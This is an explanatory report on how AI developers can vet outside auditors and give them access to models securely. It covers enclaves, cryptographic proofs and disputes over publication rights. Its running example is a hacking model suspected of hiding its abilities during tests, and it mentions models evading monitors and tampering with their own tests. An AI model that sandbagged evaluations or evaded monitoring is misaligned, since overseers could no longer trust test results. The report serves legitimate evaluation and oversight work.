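Developers have good reason to vet outsiders before showing them more than the public sees, because even a well-qualified and independent auditor can leak secrets, on purpose or by accident. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

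AI developers have no standard procedure for vetting auditors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found that developers decide on access case by case and have inconsistent security requirements. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper in May 2026 with Google's support. It draws on consultations and three workshops, which together involved 39 experts, including people from frontier developers.

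### Five steps from a question to a contract

The paper's precautions fit a simple sequence. Suppose a security firm suspects that the hacking model hides its abilities when it recognises a test, and asks the developer for access to find out.

The firm should first explain what it wants to learn, how it plans to find out, and by when, because Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only the access they need. A developer could not judge what the firm needs from a request to "assess safety".

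The developer then chooses a level of access that fits the purpose. To look for hidden abilities, the firm might need to read some of the model's internal activity, but not to change the model or see its training data. The paper uses the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, in which access to selected internal activity is grey-box and access to all of it, along with the weights, is white-box.

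Hurel and colleagues recommend a compulsory assessment of the firm's own security before access begins, because criminals can break into an honest evaluator's accounts. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. An assessor could check whether the evaluator uses hardware security keys, how it stores transcripts of its tests and who can open them.

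The fourth step is to screen the individuals. The paper recommends "security screening of personnel" but does not specify what to look for. A developer would presumably want to confirm people's identities and past employers and ask about ties to competitors. But screening has limits. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee, whom the company had chosen to hire, with stealing secrets about its AI data centres.

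Finally, the two sides agree on conditions. The paper's suggestions include accounts that expire automatically, deletion of the data after the audit, a ban on collecting the model's answers to train another model, and a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous ability. The firm would also have to report any breach of its own systems.

### The access–risk matrix

To help developers decide which precautions an evaluation needs, Hurel and colleagues drew up a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight risks. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium if it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

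| The evaluator can | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
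| See the developer's test results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A dash means the authors considered the risk not applicable. They judge the ability to change the model to be the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an evaluator could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. That danger is much smaller if the evaluator works on a copy that the developer later deletes.

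The ratings do not measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Sending inputs gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards because people bypass them that way, but any customer can try this once a model is on sale. Vetting for this access is more useful before release, or when the evaluator gets a version without safeguards. The matrix has no separate row for such versions, although they are among the most important things an evaluator of the hacking model could ask for. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

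The paper sorts its precautions by risk rather than by level of access. A developer can check which risks are rated high for the access an evaluator wants, then look up the precautions for those risks. For the security firm that wants to read internal activity, the high risks are theft and accidental exposure. The paper suggests guarding against theft by screening the firm's staff, logging and reviewing their sessions, and requiring them to destroy the data afterwards. It suggests security training and a plan for unexpected discoveries to guard against accidental exposure.

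If the firm also wanted to fine-tune the model, the paper would rate the risk of tampering as high, but it lists no precautions for that risk. The closest is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which the paper lists under jailbreaks, its term for inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts can make any kind of access more dangerous, so the paper recommends managing these for every evaluation.

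RUSI's online summary of the paper begins its recommendations with a warning not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer that refuses all deeper access may protect its secrets but miss a dangerous capability in its model. The paper does not say who should decide when a developer and an evaluator disagree about this. If an evaluator fails a security check, a sensible rule would be for the developer to try changing the working arrangements before refusing access. For example, a university laboratory with poorly protected computers could run the same tests at the developer's office, on the developer's machines.

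### When an evaluator needs a security clearance

Only a government can grant a security clearance, and an evaluator generally needs one to work with classified information. If a chatbot explains a step in building a nuclear weapon, for example, an evaluator may have to compare the answer with classified facts to check it. Testing the hacking model on a replica of an ordinary company's network would not normally require a clearance. Hurel and colleagues mention clearance as one possible basis for deciding how much access to give when the worry is that someone could use a model to cause real-world harm.

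A June 2026 White House executive order may make security clearances more important. Under the order, the US government can preview certain models before any other outsider if the developer agrees. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Evaluators without a clearance can't see the threshold, so they can't check whether it is sensible or whether a model has crossed it. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring one would exclude most foreign experts.

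### Conditions for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to the audit. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies and evaluators had discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at a rival at the same time and having company employees watch them work. Anthropic had already named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but was still working out what Faculty would have access to.

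An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a file, but might also discourage employees from speaking freely. With a colleague in the room, an engineer is less likely to admit that the company skipped a safety test. The developer would also learn what the evaluators suspect. The European Commission can avoid a similar problem in its own evaluations by requiring developers to switch off logging of evaluators' activity. A developer could reduce these problems by supervising work with the weights but leaving interviews private.

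The ban on working for a rival would protect secrets only during the assignment. An evaluator could apparently finish at OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. A waiting period would offer more protection but could leave evaluators without work. Even without a waiting period, the ban would also weaken evaluators' independence, because someone who can work inside only one company at a time has more to lose by annoying it.

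### How Europe vets researchers who want platform data

The most developed public vetting procedure is for researchers who study online platforms. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to elections. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which has been in force since 29 October 2025.

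Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a social network based in Ireland steers teenagers towards extreme diets. One of the researchers applies on the team's behalf through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. If the Dutch regulator receives the application, it forwards it to the Irish regulator with a preliminary view. The regulator in the company's home country decides, and for most of the largest services that country is Ireland.

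Each researcher must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team must also:

- disclose who is funding the project
- describe the data it wants and explain why it needs them
- identify the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality, and explain how it will reduce them

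Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that researchers must first consider whether publicly accessible data would be enough. Researchers must also belong to a research organisation, which EU law defines largely as a non-profit or public-interest body. This would rule out most commercial audit firms.

The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. It may consult experts who have no ties to the company or the researchers. If it rejects the application, it must explain why. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" stating when access begins and ends and how the company must provide the data. The regulator can require the researchers to work in a secure environment with individual accounts and logs. The company may not hinder the research by adding its own storage rules or banning standard analytical tools.

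The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the Act allows it to do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The regulator considers how likely and how serious the harm would be and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. A commercial objection can justify stricter conditions, but it doesn't automatically justify refusing access.

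The regulator must rule on the company's objection within another 15 days. A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The regulator can decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they don't reach an agreement, the regulator's decision stands, although either side can go to court at any time. If everyone used all the time allowed, the Dutch team could wait almost eight months, even without an extension or a lawsuit, and an AI developer might replace a model in less time.

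National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. One of the earliest came from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many stay to read the AI-written summary. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application. The procedure looks fair as written, but these early reports contain little information about how it works once a company objects.

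Vetted researchers' access under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platform data and gives no right to AI models as such. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so from January 2027 vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI too. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that researchers could study how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. They think the ordinary chat function may also count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The designation does not entitle researchers to ChatGPT's weights or to a version without safeguards.

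### Shutting out critics and foreigners

A company can also misuse vetting to exclude its critics, or a government to exclude foreigners. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, whether they publish their criteria, and what applicants can do if they are refused.

Vetting by a company can go badly, as it did at the social network X. Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, platforms decide which researchers qualify for access to publicly available data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received. Some of the rejected researchers may not have qualified, and the figure doesn't show that X singled out critics. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included making access unduly difficult for researchers.

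Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that studies online debate around elections, had to sue X for data. It lost its first case, over research on German elections, because the court thought it had waited too long. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to provide data for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes how X repeatedly asked applicants for more information, sometimes with no end in sight. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to reform its vetting, but did not disclose the new process. An AI developer could also use repeated requests for information to block an evaluator it disliked without formally refusing access.

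Governments can exclude people much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order followed a disagreement about a possible way around the models' safeguards. To avoid violating the order, Anthropic suspended access for every customer. The order also covered foreign evaluators, regardless of how good their security was or how much their work might have helped settle the disagreement.

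Some vetting is still hard to avoid, because a developer that gave a hacking model without safeguards to anyone who asked would soon give it to a criminal. OpenAI, for example, checks security researchers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme before giving them more permissive models. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and for giving them different levels of access. It mainly criticises secret or improvised criteria and the lack of accountability. The Digital Services Act addresses much of this criticism with published criteria, written reasons and a regulator that decides instead of the company. A similar system for AI models would need shorter deadlines and would have to admit commercial auditors.

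### A safe harbour for researchers nobody has vetted

Many researchers test models without special access, through the same chatbot as everyone else. If they try to get past its safeguards, they may break the company's terms of service, even if they only want to report the weakness. The company could then suspend their accounts or take legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of this discourages useful research, and proposed that developers make two promises.

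Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours. The first is legal: a company would not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The second is technical and would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to those it had suspended. Neither safe harbour would give researchers access to the weights or anything else that is not public. An honest tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request, so Longpre and colleagues rely on what researchers do with a weakness they find, and in particular on whether they report it responsibly.

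The proposal still depends largely on what each company will promise. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because many of the obstacles researchers described did not come from copyright law. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts include safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research, but these would protect only researchers who already have an agreement with the developer.

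X has had to go further with public data. Under the remedies the Commission accepted in July 2026, X's terms of service must state that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from collecting such data automatically. From January 2027, eligible researchers will also have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. It is unclear whether that right would protect someone who deliberately tries to break ChatGPT's safeguards.

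## How can a model be opened to auditors without being leaked?

Vetting lowers the risk of a leak, but even a trustworthy auditor can lose a laptop, so developers can also limit how much sensitive material the auditor holds. They can keep the model on their own servers and build a special interface to it, or bring the auditor to their own premises and machines. They can also run the test in a secure enclave, which is hardware that prevents either side from looking into a program as it runs and proves which program ran. A fourth method, still mostly experimental, relies on a mathematical proof instead of special hardware.

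| Arrangement | Can the auditor copy the weights? | Can the developer see the questions? | Can the auditor check which model ran? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface | No, but the answers leak some information | Yes | No | Engineering and staff time |
| Developer's premises | Only by getting past the security | Usually | Partly, by inspecting the machines | Supervision and travel |
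| Secure enclave | No, if the enclave holds | No, if the enclave holds | Yes, if the enclave holds | Agreeing on the code |
| Cryptographic proof | No | Yes, once the test begins | Yes | Computing time |

Auditors need to keep their test questions secret because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. A model trained on 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, for example, might refuse all of them and still help with a new one. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. A model can also be trained on the questions by accident, if logs of a test end up in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

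### A special interface

If the security firm wants to read some of the hacking model's internal activity, the developer can build an interface that accepts a prompt, runs the model on the developer's own servers and returns the activity of one layer, so the firm never holds the weights. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting such an interface to the agreed task and reviewing the pattern of queries, which could reveal an evaluator trying to copy the model.

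The answers can still reveal part of the design. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next words from only 8,000 internal numbers. Someone who collects more than 8,000 full sets of scores can use linear algebra to find that they vary in only 8,000 independent ways, which reveals the width of the network. The developer can make this harder by rounding the scores or returning only a few of them, but this also makes the auditor's measurements less precise.

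Building and supervising the interface takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may have few people with the right experience. The auditor has to send its questions in readable form and trust the developer's promise not to keep them. It also has to trust that the right model is answering. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a provider could quietly serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises.

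### The developer's own rooms and machines

An auditor who works in the developer's building can have much deeper access, because the weights don't have to leave. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use routinely, including document-review rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for devices the company does not own. Hurel and colleagues add computers from which nobody can export data.

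The size of a frontier model also helps to protect it. If the weights are one terabyte and an auditor can remove at most one gigabyte of notes a day, copying the weights would take 1,000 days. Ideas are harder to contain because an auditor could memorise the outline of a training method in an afternoon.

For an on-site audit, the developer has to provide a room, machines and probably an escort, while the auditor has to work without some of its usual tools and colleagues. The developer can also see the auditor's questions if its machines log them, though the European Commission can require logging to be switched off for its own evaluations. Being on site does let the auditor follow up a surprising result immediately and ask an engineer about it. Nobody seems to have published a trial measuring how well on-site work protects a frontier model or how much it slows an audit, so the case for it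 rests mainly on experience in other industries.

### An enclave audit, step by step

The manufacturer of an enclave chip builds secret numbers into it and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's digital signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the owner of the computer sees only scrambled data. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single line. It then signs the fingerprint to produce what engineers call an attestation.

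A fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone who rebuilds the software from it gets the same fingerprint.

Suppose the developer of the hacking model wants to protect its weights, and the security firm wants to protect 500 test questions. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the audit would run as follows:

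1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint, checks the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The request includes a new random number so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. If necessary, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
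4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The firm uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers. Everything travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but software checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, such as multiplying matrices. None of those functions can send data out.
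6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test.
7. The enclave sends the agreed result, such as the percentage of attacks the model helped with, to whichever side the two have chosen, or to both. It then shuts down and the temporary key disappears.

The two sides have to choose carefully which results to release. A single percentage reveals almost nothing about the weights, but 10,000 full answers could help a rival train a similar model. A scoring program could even be written to hide pieces of the weights in a long table of results, which is one reason for the developer to review the firm's code.

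Both sides also have to trust that the chip's manufacturer won't collude with the cloud company and that the enclave's software has no serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages with AI, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Enclaves for audits would need similar reviews before a developer trusted them with its most valuable weights.

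### The enclave trials so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Neither side used real secrets, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

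In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a version in which the enclave also publishes the result in a public registry, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested. A registry would also expose a developer that tested many versions and advertised only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a developer privately entered 27 versions in a public chatbot ranking and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions were given a test with a standard error of 1 point, the top score would typically be about 2 points too high by luck alone.

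Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80 in the enclave, compared with 8 minutes and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the cost difference came from the lack of a GPU. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so results for a compressed model may not hold for the full one.

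In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. AVERI tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves.

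This is the best evidence so far that a large developer will put a commercial model into an enclave with an outsider's secret test. But Trask and colleagues, half of them affiliated with Google, report no scores and acknowledge several gaps in the protection. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google more than an ideal enclave would require.

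Flash Lite is a small, cheap model that fitted on a single GPU, although Trask and colleagues call it "frontier class". A larger model needs many GPUs, and the connections between them need protection too. Even the timing of encrypted messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model's design. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that enclave evaluations needed large gains in efficiency before they would be practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues are more optimistic and put the computing overhead below 5%, but they take that figure from Nvidia, which makes the GPU. No published trial has yet tested an enclave audit on one of the largest models.

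### A mathematical proof of the result

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the statement might be that a particular model achieved a certain score on a specific set of questions.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to audit a model without revealing its weights. The auditor says how it will calculate the score, and the developer sends a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the questions only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check without running the model.

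The proof can be short because the auditor doesn't repeat the calculation. Much of a language model's work is adding up long lists of products. Suppose the developer claims that about a billion products add up to 7. A method called sumcheck reduces this claim over 30 rounds, each of which halves the number of products. In each round the developer sends a simple formula, and the auditor replies with a random number that determines the next, smaller claim. If the original total was false, the smaller claim will almost certainly be false too. The final claim is small enough for the auditor to check against the commitment. For calculations that are not sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

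Creating the proof is much slower than running the model. The developer has to redo the model's approximate arithmetic with exact whole numbers, which AI chips are not designed for, and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 500 such prompts would take more than four and a half days on one GPU. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving the same prompts for a trillion-parameter model would take almost a year.

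Newer methods are faster. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, although they timed only the main operations and used a 512-token text. Xia and colleagues also list a company's announcement of a system that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, the largest in their comparison. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the 803-second result, but they caution that such times are hard to compare because security and settings differ.

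A faster option is to check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks the values along one path through the network. It takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, each check reveals some of the weights and gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

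These proofs protect the developer's secrets better than the auditor's. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) states that its system hides the weights from the auditor but not the prompt from the developer. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer also sees the questions, but only after committing to the weights, so the auditor can trust that test. The developer could still train its next model on those questions, so the auditor would need new ones for each audit. An enclave would let the auditor reuse them.

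### Audits that do not fit in a box

Enclaves and proofs work best when both sides can agree on the whole test in advance. An investigator who suspects that the hacking model hides its abilities cannot do that. They might read some of its answers, notice something odd, examine its internal activity and then write a different test. If each new program took 28 minutes to agree on and run, as in the 2024 pilot, 50 programs would take more than 23 hours of both sides' time.

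The two sides could instead approve a general tool once, such as a chat window or a program that returns the activity of any layer. This would keep the auditor's questions secret and save time, but give the developer much less control over the tool's output.

Tests of AI agents are difficult for a different reason. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, the auditor has to give it tools and a network to attack, but an enclave is secure partly because it restricts outside connections. The auditor could build a practice network inside the enclave, but both sides would then have more code to review. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could even stop a model that tampered with its own test, because the fingerprint would no longer match. However, they describe the chip taking the fingerprint as the software loads, so an enclave would need further checks to catch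 later changes.

Enclaves and proofs don't help answer questions about the developer's conduct, such as why a manager overruled the safety team. A reading room at the developer's office is more useful for those.

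## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

An enclave audit ends with a result that both sides agreed in advance to release, but most other audits end with a written report that the developer may dislike. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators editorial freedom. Reuters reported that by early October both were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. They have since agreed to better terms with some evaluators, but the public may still not see the evidence behind a finding.

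### What confidentiality terms protect

A developer has good reasons to keep some of an auditor's notes unpublished. The notes may contain trade secrets, customers' personal data, or a precise description of how to get past a safeguard.

An attack method may become harmless once the developer has fixed the weakness, so a short delay before publication can be enough. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. Delay doesn't solve the problem for a customer's medical history, which will still be private in ten years, but an auditor can nearly always leave it out without weakening the report.

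Trade secrets are harder to handle because the same fact can be valuable to a rival and important to the public. For example, a secret design feature might let the hacking model plan an attack without writing down its reasoning, and the developer's monitoring might then miss the attack. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

### Four rights over a report

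A developer may have the right to correct facts in an auditor's report, redact parts of it, or delay or approve its publication. An auditor of the hacking model might write: "The model broke into our practice hospital network in 7 of 20 attempts, after we disguised the request as a maintenance job. The developer's monitor raised no alarm."

| The developer's right | How the developer uses it | What the public reads |
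|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Points out that the auditor left a password in the test files, which explains two of the break-ins | The same finding, with "5 of 20 attempts" |
| Redact | Removes the description of the disguise | "The model broke into our practice hospital network in 7 of 20 attempts, after (passage removed). The developer's monitor raised no alarm." |
| Delay | Takes 90 days to repair the monitor | The full finding, three months later |
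| Approve | Refuses consent until the auditor softens the wording | "The model showed some hacking ability in tests", or nothing |

A developer's corrections improve a report as long as the auditor decides whether they are right. Redaction can be minor, as in the table, or can hide the finding if the developer also removes the numbers and the sentence about the monitor. A delay does more damage if the model goes on sale before the report is published. The right to approve a report is the most powerful because a developer that can block publication can demand any other change in return for its consent.

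OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, among those published after such a review.

The post also reproduces excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. Under one clause, the outputs of "non-public" models are confidential, along with any work an evaluator produces by using them. A model stops being non-public when OpenAI releases it, so the clause can delay publication, or prevent it permanently if OpenAI only ever uses the model internally. Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not freely tell readers that it had needed OpenAI's approval.

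### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies were worried that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals.

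Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

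These replies leave much of the Reuters account undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's denial concerned only the full text, and a year earlier the company had described approval as part of its normal process. But the sources were anonymous, and neither company has published the drafts, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the companies demanded or from whom.

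Reuters also saw a contract with a clause that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, and their effect depends on how "confidential" is defined. The evaluator can still report almost everything it finds if the definition covers only things like the weights and the training code. But if it covers the evaluator's own results, as in OpenAI's excerpts, the company can in effect approve or block their publication.

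A developer can also influence a report without any such right. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, used OpenAI's internal records to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. After OpenAI commented on their draft, the two groups edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The groups stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about the text. Auditors would have the same worry even under better contract terms.

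### The terms they agreed

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact.

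Newer partners get less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

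Some caution with a new partner makes sense because an inexperienced evaluator may not recognise a trade secret, but a right to redact would solve that problem. A right to approve, combined with the prospect of promotion to a higher tier, gives a new evaluator a reason to write something Anthropic will like. There is no public evidence that SecureBio has written to please Anthropic, and it published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report.

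METR has published harsh criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Redaction can still remove important evidence. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR told readers that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Disclosing this is much better than leaving an unmarked gap. However, an analysis of bottlenecks doesn't obviously belong in the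 same category as customer data or model architecture, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic was right to remove it without seeing it.

An earlier METR study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost less to redaction. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Every audit report could include a statement like this, because it helps readers without revealing the developer's confidential information.

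OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations is tighter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If Apollo can't confirm the claim itself and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from an employee's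 faulty memory, but Apollo could do that by labelling the remark as unconfirmed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will also choose which employees Apollo can speak to.

The other assessors' terms differ. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, according to thezvi, and a developer may use its most capable models internally for months. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. No later terms seem to have become public by early December.

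### What employees may tell an auditor

Publication rights are less useful if the developer's employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. They warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed them for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information.

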